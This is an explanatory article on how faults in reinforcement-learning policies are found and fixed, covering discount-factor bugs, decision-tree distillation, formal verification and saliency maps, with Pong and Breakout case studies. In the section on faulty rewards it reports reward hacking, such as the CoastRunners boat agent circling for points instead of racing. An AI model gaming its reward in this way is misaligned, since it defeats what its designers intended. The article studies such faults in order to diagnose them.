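# Debuggability and interpretability of reinforcement-learning policies, and how they are measured

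## What a reinforcement-learning policy is and what it means to debug one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot arm, a junction with traffic lights) and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In most current systems the policy is stored in a neural network as a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer. Debugging such a policy means finding out why it misbehaves and fixing it, without source code in which to look for the mistake.

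### A grid with two treasures

The basic terms are easiest to see on a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose Treasure Grid, a six-by-six gridworld with a large treasure worth 10 points, a small one worth 1, and pits that subtract 5. Suppose the agent starts in the top row, in the second square from the left. The small treasure is immediately to its west, a pit is immediately to its east, and the large treasure is four squares east, in the top right-hand corner. An episode, which is one attempt from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches either treasure. The agent can keep moving after it enters a pit.

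The state is the information on which a choice depends, here simply the square the agent occupies. The actions are the moves; from the top row the agent can go west, east or south. Each move brings a reward, zero on an empty square, and a new state. When the new state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the agent got there, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical frame of the field. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counted at a discount:

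G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ is the reward for the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point on the sixth move counts for 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, gives several reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that the sum stays finite however long the episode runs.

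| Route from the start | Moves | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West to the small treasure | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| East through the pit to the large treasure | 4 | 4.70 | −4.73 |
| South and round the pit to the large treasure | 6 | 9.51 | 0.02 |

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The Q-function gives the same estimate for a state and a first action together. With γ at 0.99, and an agent that carries on as well as it can, Q at the start is 1.00 for west, 4.70 for east and 9.51 for south. A policy can then simply take the action with the highest Q. Q-learning, one of the methods described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), learns these values by working backwards from the reward. A square one move from the large treasure has a value of 10, a square two moves away 9.90, and the next 9.80,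 down to 9.51 at the start. The agent has no map, so it has to learn these values by exploring. Each move shifts one estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next square.

A table can hold an entry for each of the thirty-six squares, but a game screen has far too many possible states, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in the state and outputs an estimate or a probability for each action.

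### Why a faulty policy is hard to debug

Suppose a programmer types 0.3 instead of 0.99 for the discount factor, a fault that Rachum and colleagues list as "mild myopia". The value of the route to the large treasure shrinks to 0.02, as the last column of the table shows, and the agent learns to step west, take one point and stop. The 1990 glossary of software terms from the IEEE, a professional body of engineers, distinguishes the mistake a person makes (here, typing the wrong number), the fault it leaves in the program (the 0.3), the failure that results (the step west), and the error, which is the amount by which the result is off (the nine missing points).

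Ordinary debugging starts from the failure and works back to the fault. This is harder with a policy because nothing crashes, which leaves little evidence to start from. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which leave error messages or memory dumps, from silent bugs, which produce wrong behaviour without warning. The short-sighted agent has a silent bug. Its return rises during training from early losses, when it falls into pits, to a steady 1, and a programmer who did not know that 10 was available could mistake this for success. *Debugging RL*, a guide from the machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends checking more than whether rewards go up, because an agent may have found the easiest component of the reward to earn and got stuck there.

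A programmer also can't trace a policy's bad decision back to a line of code. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, point out that nobody writes the agent's decision logic; the agent learns it by interacting with its environment. Breakpoints, which pause an ordinary program so that a programmer can inspect it, don't help with a neural network. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) calls it hardly possible for people to debug behaviour encoded in weights. In the grid example, the source code does contain a faulty line, the one with the 0.3, but nothing in the agent's behaviour leads to it.

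Delayed rewards make mistakes harder to trace. The agent gives up nine points on its first move, but it would have received the large treasure's reward only on the sixth. In a long game, thousands of moves may separate a mistake from its effect on the score, and the final score does not show which moves mattered.

Bouchoucha and colleagues add that the agent gathers its own data, which creates a difficulty largely absent when learning from a fixed set of examples. If the agent never goes south, it never collects the experience that would correct it. The training loss, which programmers usually watch, doesn't necessarily track performance, and results vary so much between runs with different random starting points that a single run is weak evidence.

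### Three places where the fault can lie

Suppose the agent trains on many layouts, so that the state now includes the positions of the treasures and pits, and after training it steps west on the layout above. This failure could come from a fault in the training code, in the reward or environment, or in the learned function itself.

The mistyped discount is a fault in the training code, the kind Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer to diagnose. The tool watches a training run and warns when it breaks an expected pattern, for instance when the agent repeats an action more than ten times in an episode or the rate of random exploration drops too fast. They tried it on 12 faults in 11 programs that users had posted on Stack Overflow, and it diagnosed ten. One of the two it missed was a wrong computation of the discounted reward, similar to the fault in the grid. In a second trial, on a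 program in which the researchers had planted faults, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many with the tool as by hand. The results are encouraging, but the sample in the first trial is narrow, since nine of its 11 programs trained an agent for the same toy task, balancing a pole on a cart. Such faults remain a problem, and *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses silent ones that occur where the environment and the training program meet.

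Alternatively, the code runs as intended but the reward is wrong. If the designers cap every reward at 1, as is common when training game players, the large treasure is worth 0.95 at the start and the small one 1. The agent then goes west because going west is in fact worth more. The best-known faulty reward is from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, whose score counts targets hit along the course rather than progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was about 20 percent above that of human players, so the problem was visible only from watching the boat. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

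An environment's physics can also be wrong. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) deals with simulator faults such as two swapped observations, a wrong mass or a term missing from the equations of motion. Its method identified the altered parameter in all seven test faults that changed a single physical parameter.

The network may have learned the wrong thing even if the code and reward are both sound. If the large treasure was the nearest one in every training layout, an agent that learned to head for the nearest treasure would earn full reward in training but go west here. Nearness is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language processing, in which models that had to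 judge whether one sentence follows from another could answer correctly after seeing only one of the two.

Shortcuts become visible under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained in and those it meets later. Shift can also cause a policy that took no shortcut to fail. Rachum and colleagues plan a test case in which an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer weather must do so in winter, with no bug in the code.

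The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a longer list of a dozen sources of failure, from the observations to the deployment pipeline. Most of them fit under the same three headings. The evaluation protocol is an exception, because a faulty test can make a sound policy look broken.

### Interpretability, explanation and debuggability

A policy is interpretable to the extent that a person can examine it and understand how it chooses its actions. An explanation method takes a finished policy and produces an account of its behaviour, such as a heat map, a video or a decision tree. The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use "interpretability" for any ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand, which covers both interpretable policies and explanation methods.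 Bekkemoen, following earlier work, calls interpretability passive and explainability active. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined.

Lipton responded by splitting the idea into narrower notions. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. This can depend on either the size of the whole model or the computation behind a single prediction, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a balanced decision tree with 1,023 yes-or-no questions is too big to keep in one's head, but any one decision takes only ten of them. Lipton also denied that any family of models is interpretable by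 nature, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

A policy can be simulatable in both senses and still be hard to debug. On the single fixed grid, the short-sighted policy is a table of 36 arrows, and anyone can see that the arrow at the start points west. But the table doesn't show that the arrow points west because the discount factor was set to 0.3.

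Debuggability is how easily people can detect, locate, explain and repair a fault in a policy, and check the repair. No definition is generally accepted. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) equates it with the ease of debugging a system, and reports that one practitioner could not reproduce a bug because the daily update had already replaced the data that triggered it. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) defines it as the extent to which people can analyse a system's inner workings to understand why it behaves as it does. This covers only diagnosis, so a policy could count as debuggable even if nobody could repair it. Rachum and colleagues also treat debugging and diagnosis as synonyms, which is a little odd because the test they propose scores repairs.

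### The five steps

The IEEE glossary defines debugging as detecting, locating and correcting faults. For a learned policy, explaining the fault before the repair and checking the result afterwards should be listed as separate steps. Explanation needs its own step because tracing a failure to "the network" explains very little, whereas finding the bad line in an ordinary program usually explains the failure.

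To detect the fault in the grid, someone has to notice that the agent collects 1 when it could have collected 10. This requires either a standard to compare the result against or, as with the boat, watching what the agent does. Locating the fault means deciding whether it is the mistyped discount, the capped reward or the shortcut.

Explaining a fault means describing how it produces the behaviour, in a form that could turn out false. Lee and colleagues emphasise this step most, because an account that only redescribes the behaviour gives the person repairing the policy nothing to test. In the grid example, if the discount factor is 0.3, the agent should pass up the small treasure next to the agent for a large one two moves away, which is worth 3, but not for a large one three moves away, which is worth 0.9. An agent with capped rewards, or one that heads for the nearest treasure, would take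 the small treasure both times. Moving the large treasure to within two moves therefore distinguishes the discount factor from the other two possible causes, and the log of training rewards can distinguish those two from each other.

Developers can fix a bad discount by correcting the number and training again. To fix a shortcut, they can retrain on better layouts or alter the network directly, though Lee and colleagues are cautious about direct alteration. In language models, changing an internal feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature tied to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to web text.

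Retraining can change what the agent does on every square, including those where it was right. The fix therefore needs testing on held-out layouts, which were not used to find or fix the fault, and preferably over several training runs.

### Ways of measuring

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, as the boat's score was. They sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, without human participants. Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, and application-grounded evaluation has people, ideally experts, do the real one. Each level provides better evidence than the one before it but takes more resources.

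Automatic proxies, such as model size and fidelity, belong to the functionally-grounded level. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a simplified copy matches what the original policy does, and it is commonly used to evaluate decision trees copied from trained networks. Proxies are easy to compute and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. An average can also hide a serious error. A copy of the sound grid policy that agrees with it on 35 of the 36 squares has a fidelity of 97 percent, but if the remaining square is the start, the copy may collect 1 point where the original collects 10.

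Tests with people range from satisfaction ratings to tasks with a right answer, such as identifying what a game-playing policy is trying to do. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and works out what change would produce a different one. Someone who correctly predicts that the short-sighted agent will step west has predicted well even if that step is a mistake, but they may not know why the agent takes it, which a developer needs to know. Application-grounded tests come closer to meeting that need because they measure success at the real job, such as finding errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations written by people as the baseline for these tests.

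Repair success measures how well an explanation method helps a developer fix an agent. Researchers plant a fault, provide the explanation method, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair. Rachum and colleagues propose scoring the share of lost performance that the repair recovers. If the broken grid agent got 1 point, a sound one gets 10, and the repaired one gets 5 by going through the pit, the score would be four ninths. An attractive picture that doesn't help anyone fix the agent scores zero. In their design, the repairer is a language model. Because the score depends on its skill, they compare it with the same model working without any explanation. They also concede that a method might raise the score without producing any understanding.

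## Decision trees and short programs copied from a trained network

When a network's weights are too hard to read, developers can train a simpler model to copy the network's actions and then read the copy. Researchers call this distillation. The copy is usually a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that leads to an action. Each question is a node, as is each action at the end of a branch. Developers can also use software to prove properties of the tree, or use the tree in place of the network.

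### How the copying works

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Developers let the network play, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a tree to the record. The tree learns only about states that the network visits. On the treasure grid, a sound policy never enters the bottom left corner, so the record contains nothing about it. If the tree makes a wrong move and ends up there, it will probably make more mistakes, a problem that *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) calls error accumulation.

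DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by also training the tree on states it reaches itself. Developers first fit a tree by behaviour cloning. They then run the tree and record the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches. They add these examples to the training data, fit a new tree to all of it, and repeat.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. A variant, Q-DAgger, weights each state by the gap between the network's value for it and its Q for the worst available action:

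w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

At the start of the treasure grid, the weight is 9.51 − 1.00 = 8.51, because stepping west ends the episode with a single point. On an open square six moves from the large treasure, where the worst move only adds two moves to the route, the weight is 9.51 − 9.32 = 0.19. A mistake at the start therefore counts about 45 times as much as one on the open square.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced this weighting and used it in VIPER, an algorithm that builds decision trees. VIPER samples examples from the record in proportion to their weights, so that states where a wrong action does more harm appear more often, and fits the tree to the sample. In a test on Atari Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of pixels. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes scored a perfect 21 points, while DAgger needed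 7,967 nodes to do the same.

They also built a small problem in which fidelity is even more misleading than in the treasure-grid example. One copy differs from its teacher in only one state per episode but earns no reward, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum.

### Proofs about toy Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly for formal verification, in which a program called a solver either proves that a property holds for every state in some range or finds a counterexample. They started with a toy version of Pong, in which the paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the other three sides are walls. Their network and a 31-node tree copied from it both survived the full 250 steps in every test game.

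We can prove that the tree never loses by showing that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The ball's motion and the tree's choices both follow linear rules within each region of the state space. The claim can therefore be written as a long formula of linear inequalities, and a solver can search for a starting position that violates it.

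The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. This failure had not appeared in 50 perfect test games. From this case, the researchers found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a question at the top of the tree that sends those states to a safer action. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. According to a footnote, the original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers could not say whether the network had faults of its own.

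A tree with three nodes got a perfect score on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.

The researchers then tried to prove that a cart-pole tree policy is stable, meaning that it brings the system back to its balance point. Neither the tree nor the network it was copied from was stable, even though the tree had a perfect score, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Better copying could not have closed this gap in the reward. They switched to a classical controller with stability guarantees as the teacher, and verified that a new three-node tree was stable in a small region around the balance point, again with approximated physics.

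### Forty thousand copies

Bastani and colleagues used node counts to compare trees, and verification times to compare trees with networks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object to node counts because a single decision passes through only a few of a tree's nodes. They object to verification times because trees and networks are verified with different software, which makes the times hard to compare.

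One study distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies. These were small neural networks, linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, decision trees, and oblique trees, in which one question can combine several inputs. About 35,000 of the copies were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games described as lists of objects.

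The researchers could not test that many policies on people, so they used two proxies for simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the effort of working through one decision, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. Both depend heavily on how the code is written, since a software library can hide a whole network behind one fast matrix operation. The researchers therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that writes out every sum and comparison and runs them in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements whatever their size, which contradicts user studies in which size mattered.

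Their example of an unfolded policy is for Mountain Car, in which a weak car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity (negative means leftwards), the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

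A reader can work these out by hand. At position −0.5 they give:

| Velocity | Push left | Do nothing | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.52 | right |
| −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | left |
| −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | right |

In the first two rows, the policy pushes in the direction the car is moving. In the third, it pushes right even though the car is drifting slowly left. Setting the scores for left and right equal shows that, at this position, the policy switches at a velocity of about −0.0088 rather than at zero. Further left, at −1.0, it switches at −0.031, so it starts pushing right while the car is still rolling left. This would be hard to find out from a network's weights. But the formulas don't show whether pushing against the motion delays the car, so a developer would have to test that by running the policy.

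Across the 40,000 policies, DAgger did better than behaviour cloning in every comparison. The copies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control tasks, but on average they did worse on robot tasks and Atari games. Trees ran faster than small networks, but a small network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters, so which type counts as more interpretable depends on the measure.

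Simpler policies sometimes earned as much reward as complex ones, or more. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong, a tree gave the best compromise, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, although trees may just suit Pong. None of the copies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers. The size of the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

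To test verification, they generated 500 random questions per environment, each asking whether any state in a given range leads to a given action, and timed how long it took to prove that none does. Verification time fell exponentially as the policies became simpler. They ran this test only on small networks, to avoid the software mismatch they had criticised. The result therefore supports using the stand-ins on networks, but they remain untested on trees.

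The method's main weakness is that nobody read these policies. The researchers compared their measurements with the conclusions of earlier user studies, but a processor is an odd substitute for a human reader because it multiplies 22.592 by 0.01 about as easily as it checks whether one number is larger than another, while most people find the multiplication harder.

### Giving the program to a reader

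Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, asked people to repair policies. Their system, LEAPS, searches directly for a program that earns a high reward instead of copying a network. The programs are written in a small language with moves, conditions and loops, and they control a robot that moves around a gridworld called Karel and handles markers.

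The researchers chose three tasks for which LEAPS had produced mediocre programs and gave those programs to three people who could program but didn't know the language. Each person had half an hour per program. They could change up to five statements in their first attempt, then started afresh and could change up to three.

| Task | Original return | After up to 3 edits | After up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
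| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In FourCorner, which requires visiting each corner of the grid, the original program was mostly a long string of pointless right turns. One participant added a loop that runs four times, each time moving nine squares, placing a marker and turning, and got a perfect score with three edits.

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97 percent with three edits and 125 percent with five, though FourCorner's low starting point accounts for much of this. These results are direct evidence that people can repair a policy they can read, and few interpretability studies provide such evidence. But the study had only three participants, who could watch the robot and see the return after every change, so some of the improvement may have come from trial and error. They also made the three-edit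 attempt after the five-edit one, when they already knew the program.

Using a language model as the reader is cheaper. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 explain a program in ordinary language, without jargon or a line-by-line account. A second copy of the model tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, while a third checked the explanation for programming terms. The readability score is the closest match between the rebuilt program's behaviour and the original's in five attempts.

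One test of the score used 20 computer-written programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and padded them with useless lines. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94 percent of the time without padding, 87 percent with 10 extra lines and 73 percent with 23. A different program picked at random from the same set also matches 73 percent of the time, so by this measure the explanation had almost no value with 23 extra lines. For programs written by people, agreement fell less, from 98 to 85 percent with 71 extra lines.

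These results show that the score responds to clutter. Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with human readers, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also warn against training programs to maximise the score, because the explainer might then pass on the program without really explaining it. The score also depends on the model used. GPT-4 is now old, and a stronger model would probably rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, even though those programs would be no easier for people to understand.

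### When the copy and the network differ

A copy is an unreliable way to find a network's faults, because it may differ from the network exactly where the network fails. Failures are often rare in normal play, so a tree can miss all of them and still have high fidelity. VIPER's weighting could make this worse, because the weights come from the network's own estimates. If those estimates wrongly rate a disastrous action as harmless, the state gets a low weight, and the tree's errors there count for little in training.

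High fidelity doesn't guarantee good play. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied networks for two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one simple model matched its network in 82.9 percent of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree that matched in only 54.7 percent of states slightly outscored its network. Such a tree may be worth using, but it differs from the network too often to be a reliable guide to what is wrong with the network.

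It is best to check anything the copy suggests on the original network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. Their trees matched the networks' actions 97.9 percent of the time. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, with a collision probability of 0.3 percent against a limit of 1 percent. The researchers then ran the original networks many times and found that the networks' safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points.

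This is better evidence than fidelity alone because it measures collisions directly, but random runs can still miss rare failures. The result for the trees isn't a strict guarantee either, because it relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. With seven drones, the paper's worst-case allowance for errors in those estimates is 1.68 percentage points, which exceeds the 1 percent limit, although the paper describes the total as well below it.

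Developers can also avoid the problem by using the tree as the policy, as Bastani and colleagues intended. Any fault they find is then a fault in the system that will run. However, copying the network into a tree can lose a lot of reward. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports an average return in Lunar Lander of 241 for a network, and −197 and −150 for two sizes of tree distilled from it. The paper's own method, SYMPOL, trains a tree directly on the reward, so there is no original for it to differ from. Its tree scored −57, which is much better than the copies but far below the network.

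SYMPOL is also a good example of finding a fault by reading the policy. In a gridworld called DistShift, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and during training the goal and the lava were always in the same places. The tree solved this task every time. Reading it showed that it had learned only to avoid the lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and had not learned to look for the goal.

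Marton and colleagues read the tree before any test had failed and predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed. The agent did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks trained on the same task also failed, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. After the researchers retrained the tree on random layouts, it could solve them. The example covers every step from detecting the fault to checking the repair, but it is only one small task, designed to provoke shortcuts that depend on a fixed layout.

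### When the tree is too large to read

Distilled trees can be very large. The drone trees have between about 1,800 and 4,200 questions each, and Bastani and colleagues' tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) write that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and propose pruning them. Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

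A solver can work through thousands of nodes, so a tree too large for anyone to read may still be worth verifying. A person can also follow a single decision in a large tree, which takes at most 15 questions in a drone tree of depth 15. But they can't look over the whole tree and notice that something is missing, the way Marton and colleagues noticed that the goal was missing.

The top of a tree is sometimes informative on its own. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a policy that reroutes electricity through a grid into a tree with 199 nodes, and found that a few checks on how the substations are connected, leading to two switching actions, account for most of its behaviour. But the tree agreed with the network's preferred action in only 78.3 percent of test states, so this summary may leave out much of what the network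 does.

For easy tasks, the copy can be a single weighted sum of the inputs. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) reduced cart-pole networks to one such sum each, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors (here, the inputs). In one of these rules, the pole's angle and turning speed have equal weight, the cart's speed has about half that weight, and its position about a fifth.

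For harder tasks, researchers can limit a program's size from the start. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps the depth of its job-scheduling programs at four because people struggle with large programs, though it notes that deeper ones can perform better. The choice of programming language also imposes limits. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs directly too, warns that if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, the method may settle on a program that is readable but not very good.

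Trivedi and colleagues found the same limitation in trees. On a Karel stair-climbing task, a VIPER tree averaged 0.02 out of 1, while LEAPS produced a program with a loop that scored 1.00. The program kept its perfect score when the grid grew from 12 by 12 squares to 100 by 100. But on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square, LEAPS scored 0.45 and a neural network scored 0.90.

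A small tree can also be meaningless to its reader. Qian and colleagues used a neural network to condense pixels into 16 unnamed numbers, and the first test in their tree for Ms. Pac-Man is whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. They asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to work out which action the tree would choose. This task only requires comparing numbers, so people can do it without knowing whether Feature 12 relates to ghosts, pellets or walls. A developer would need to know that before deciding whether the test was a mistake.

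## Pong: a player that watched its opponent's paddle

A tree whose inputs have names, unlike the Ms. Pac-Man tree, can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, as happened with Atari Pong. Two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The return is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. Trained agents often reach 16 or more, while an agent that moves at random scores about −21.

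In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Pong and turned their policies into decision trees. The tree they inspected compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. An agent can win this way because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

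Watching the opponent's paddle is a shortcut that should fail when the opponent stops following the ball. In the first test, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. Agents trained on ordinary Pong, both the trees and the neural networks that saw the screen, fell to the level of random play.

A network might fail on any picture with a missing object, so a second test is more informative. In the "lazy enemy" variant, the opponent stays visible, but after returning the ball it freezes until the agent hits the ball back. Every object looks the same as before, and the only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball as it travels toward the agent. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that the scores of networks trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 on this variant.

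### How a saliency map works

Before these tests, the usual way to find out what a game-playing network relied on was a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version based on blurring. They take a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, blur a small patch, and feed the result to the network. They then compare the scores that the network gives each action before and after the blur:

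S = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

Here u is an action's score on the original frame, u′ is its score on the blurred one, and the sum is over all actions. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives 256 values of S, which set the colours of the map. A second map shows how much each blur changes the network's estimate of future reward.

Suppose a Pong network gives "up" a score of 2.0, "down" 0.5 and "stay" 0. If blurring the ball changes these scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0, then S = ½(1 + 1) = 1. If it changes them to 3.0, −0.5 and 0 instead, S is also 1, even though the first change switches the agent's preferred move from up to down and the second strengthens its preference for up. The map shows how much the output depends on a region, but not the direction of the effect or what the network uses the region for.

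Greydanus and colleagues applied their method to a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching the games, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds when they saw that, while the ball was approaching, the maps highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle, and even the ball hardly mattered. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent, and that it would not be robust.

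The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their own networks looked different, with the ball and both paddles highlighted. Such maps could come from a good player, which watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it, or from an agent that uses the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. The earlier study used a different agent, which may not have had this fault, but nobody found the fault from either study's maps.

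Saliency maps are better at exposing a shortcut when it is somewhere a good player would have no reason to look. Greydanus and colleagues added such a shortcut, "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with correct hints and others with random ones. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the agents trained with correct hints. More of the 31 students they surveyed could tell which agent was more robust with the maps than without them.

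### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in all. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" proposes writing each claim drawn from a saliency map in a form that a test could refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The test changes the game itself, using a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can move any object. Blurring part of the screen instead produces an image that the game would never show, and the network's response may mean little.

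In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks in a row. A well-known claim is that these agents learn to aim at tunnels, because tunnels light up in saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways or mirroring the whole scene. If the claim were right, the tunnel should have lit up wherever it was. Instead, the saliency pattern changed with the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

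They also tested an agent for Amidar, a maze game in which the score display was often as salient as the player's own character. They froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because it died early. But the display's saliency stayed almost the same, and its changes were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward. The saliency map correctly showed that the display mattered to the agent, which is useful to know because a good player has little reason to look at the score. It could not show how the agent used the display, or which changes would reduce its reward the most.

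In a third test, people looking at saliency maps of Amidar thought enemies became more salient as they came closer to the player. Measured salience had no substantial relationship to distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it, so the error here was in how people read the maps.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations. They did not test Pong, but their method suits it well. The Pong maps highlight the ball and paddles, which suggests that the agent returns the ball because it has learned to track it. If so, the agent should still return the ball when the opponent freezes, but the networks' scores on the lazy-enemy variant show that it does not.

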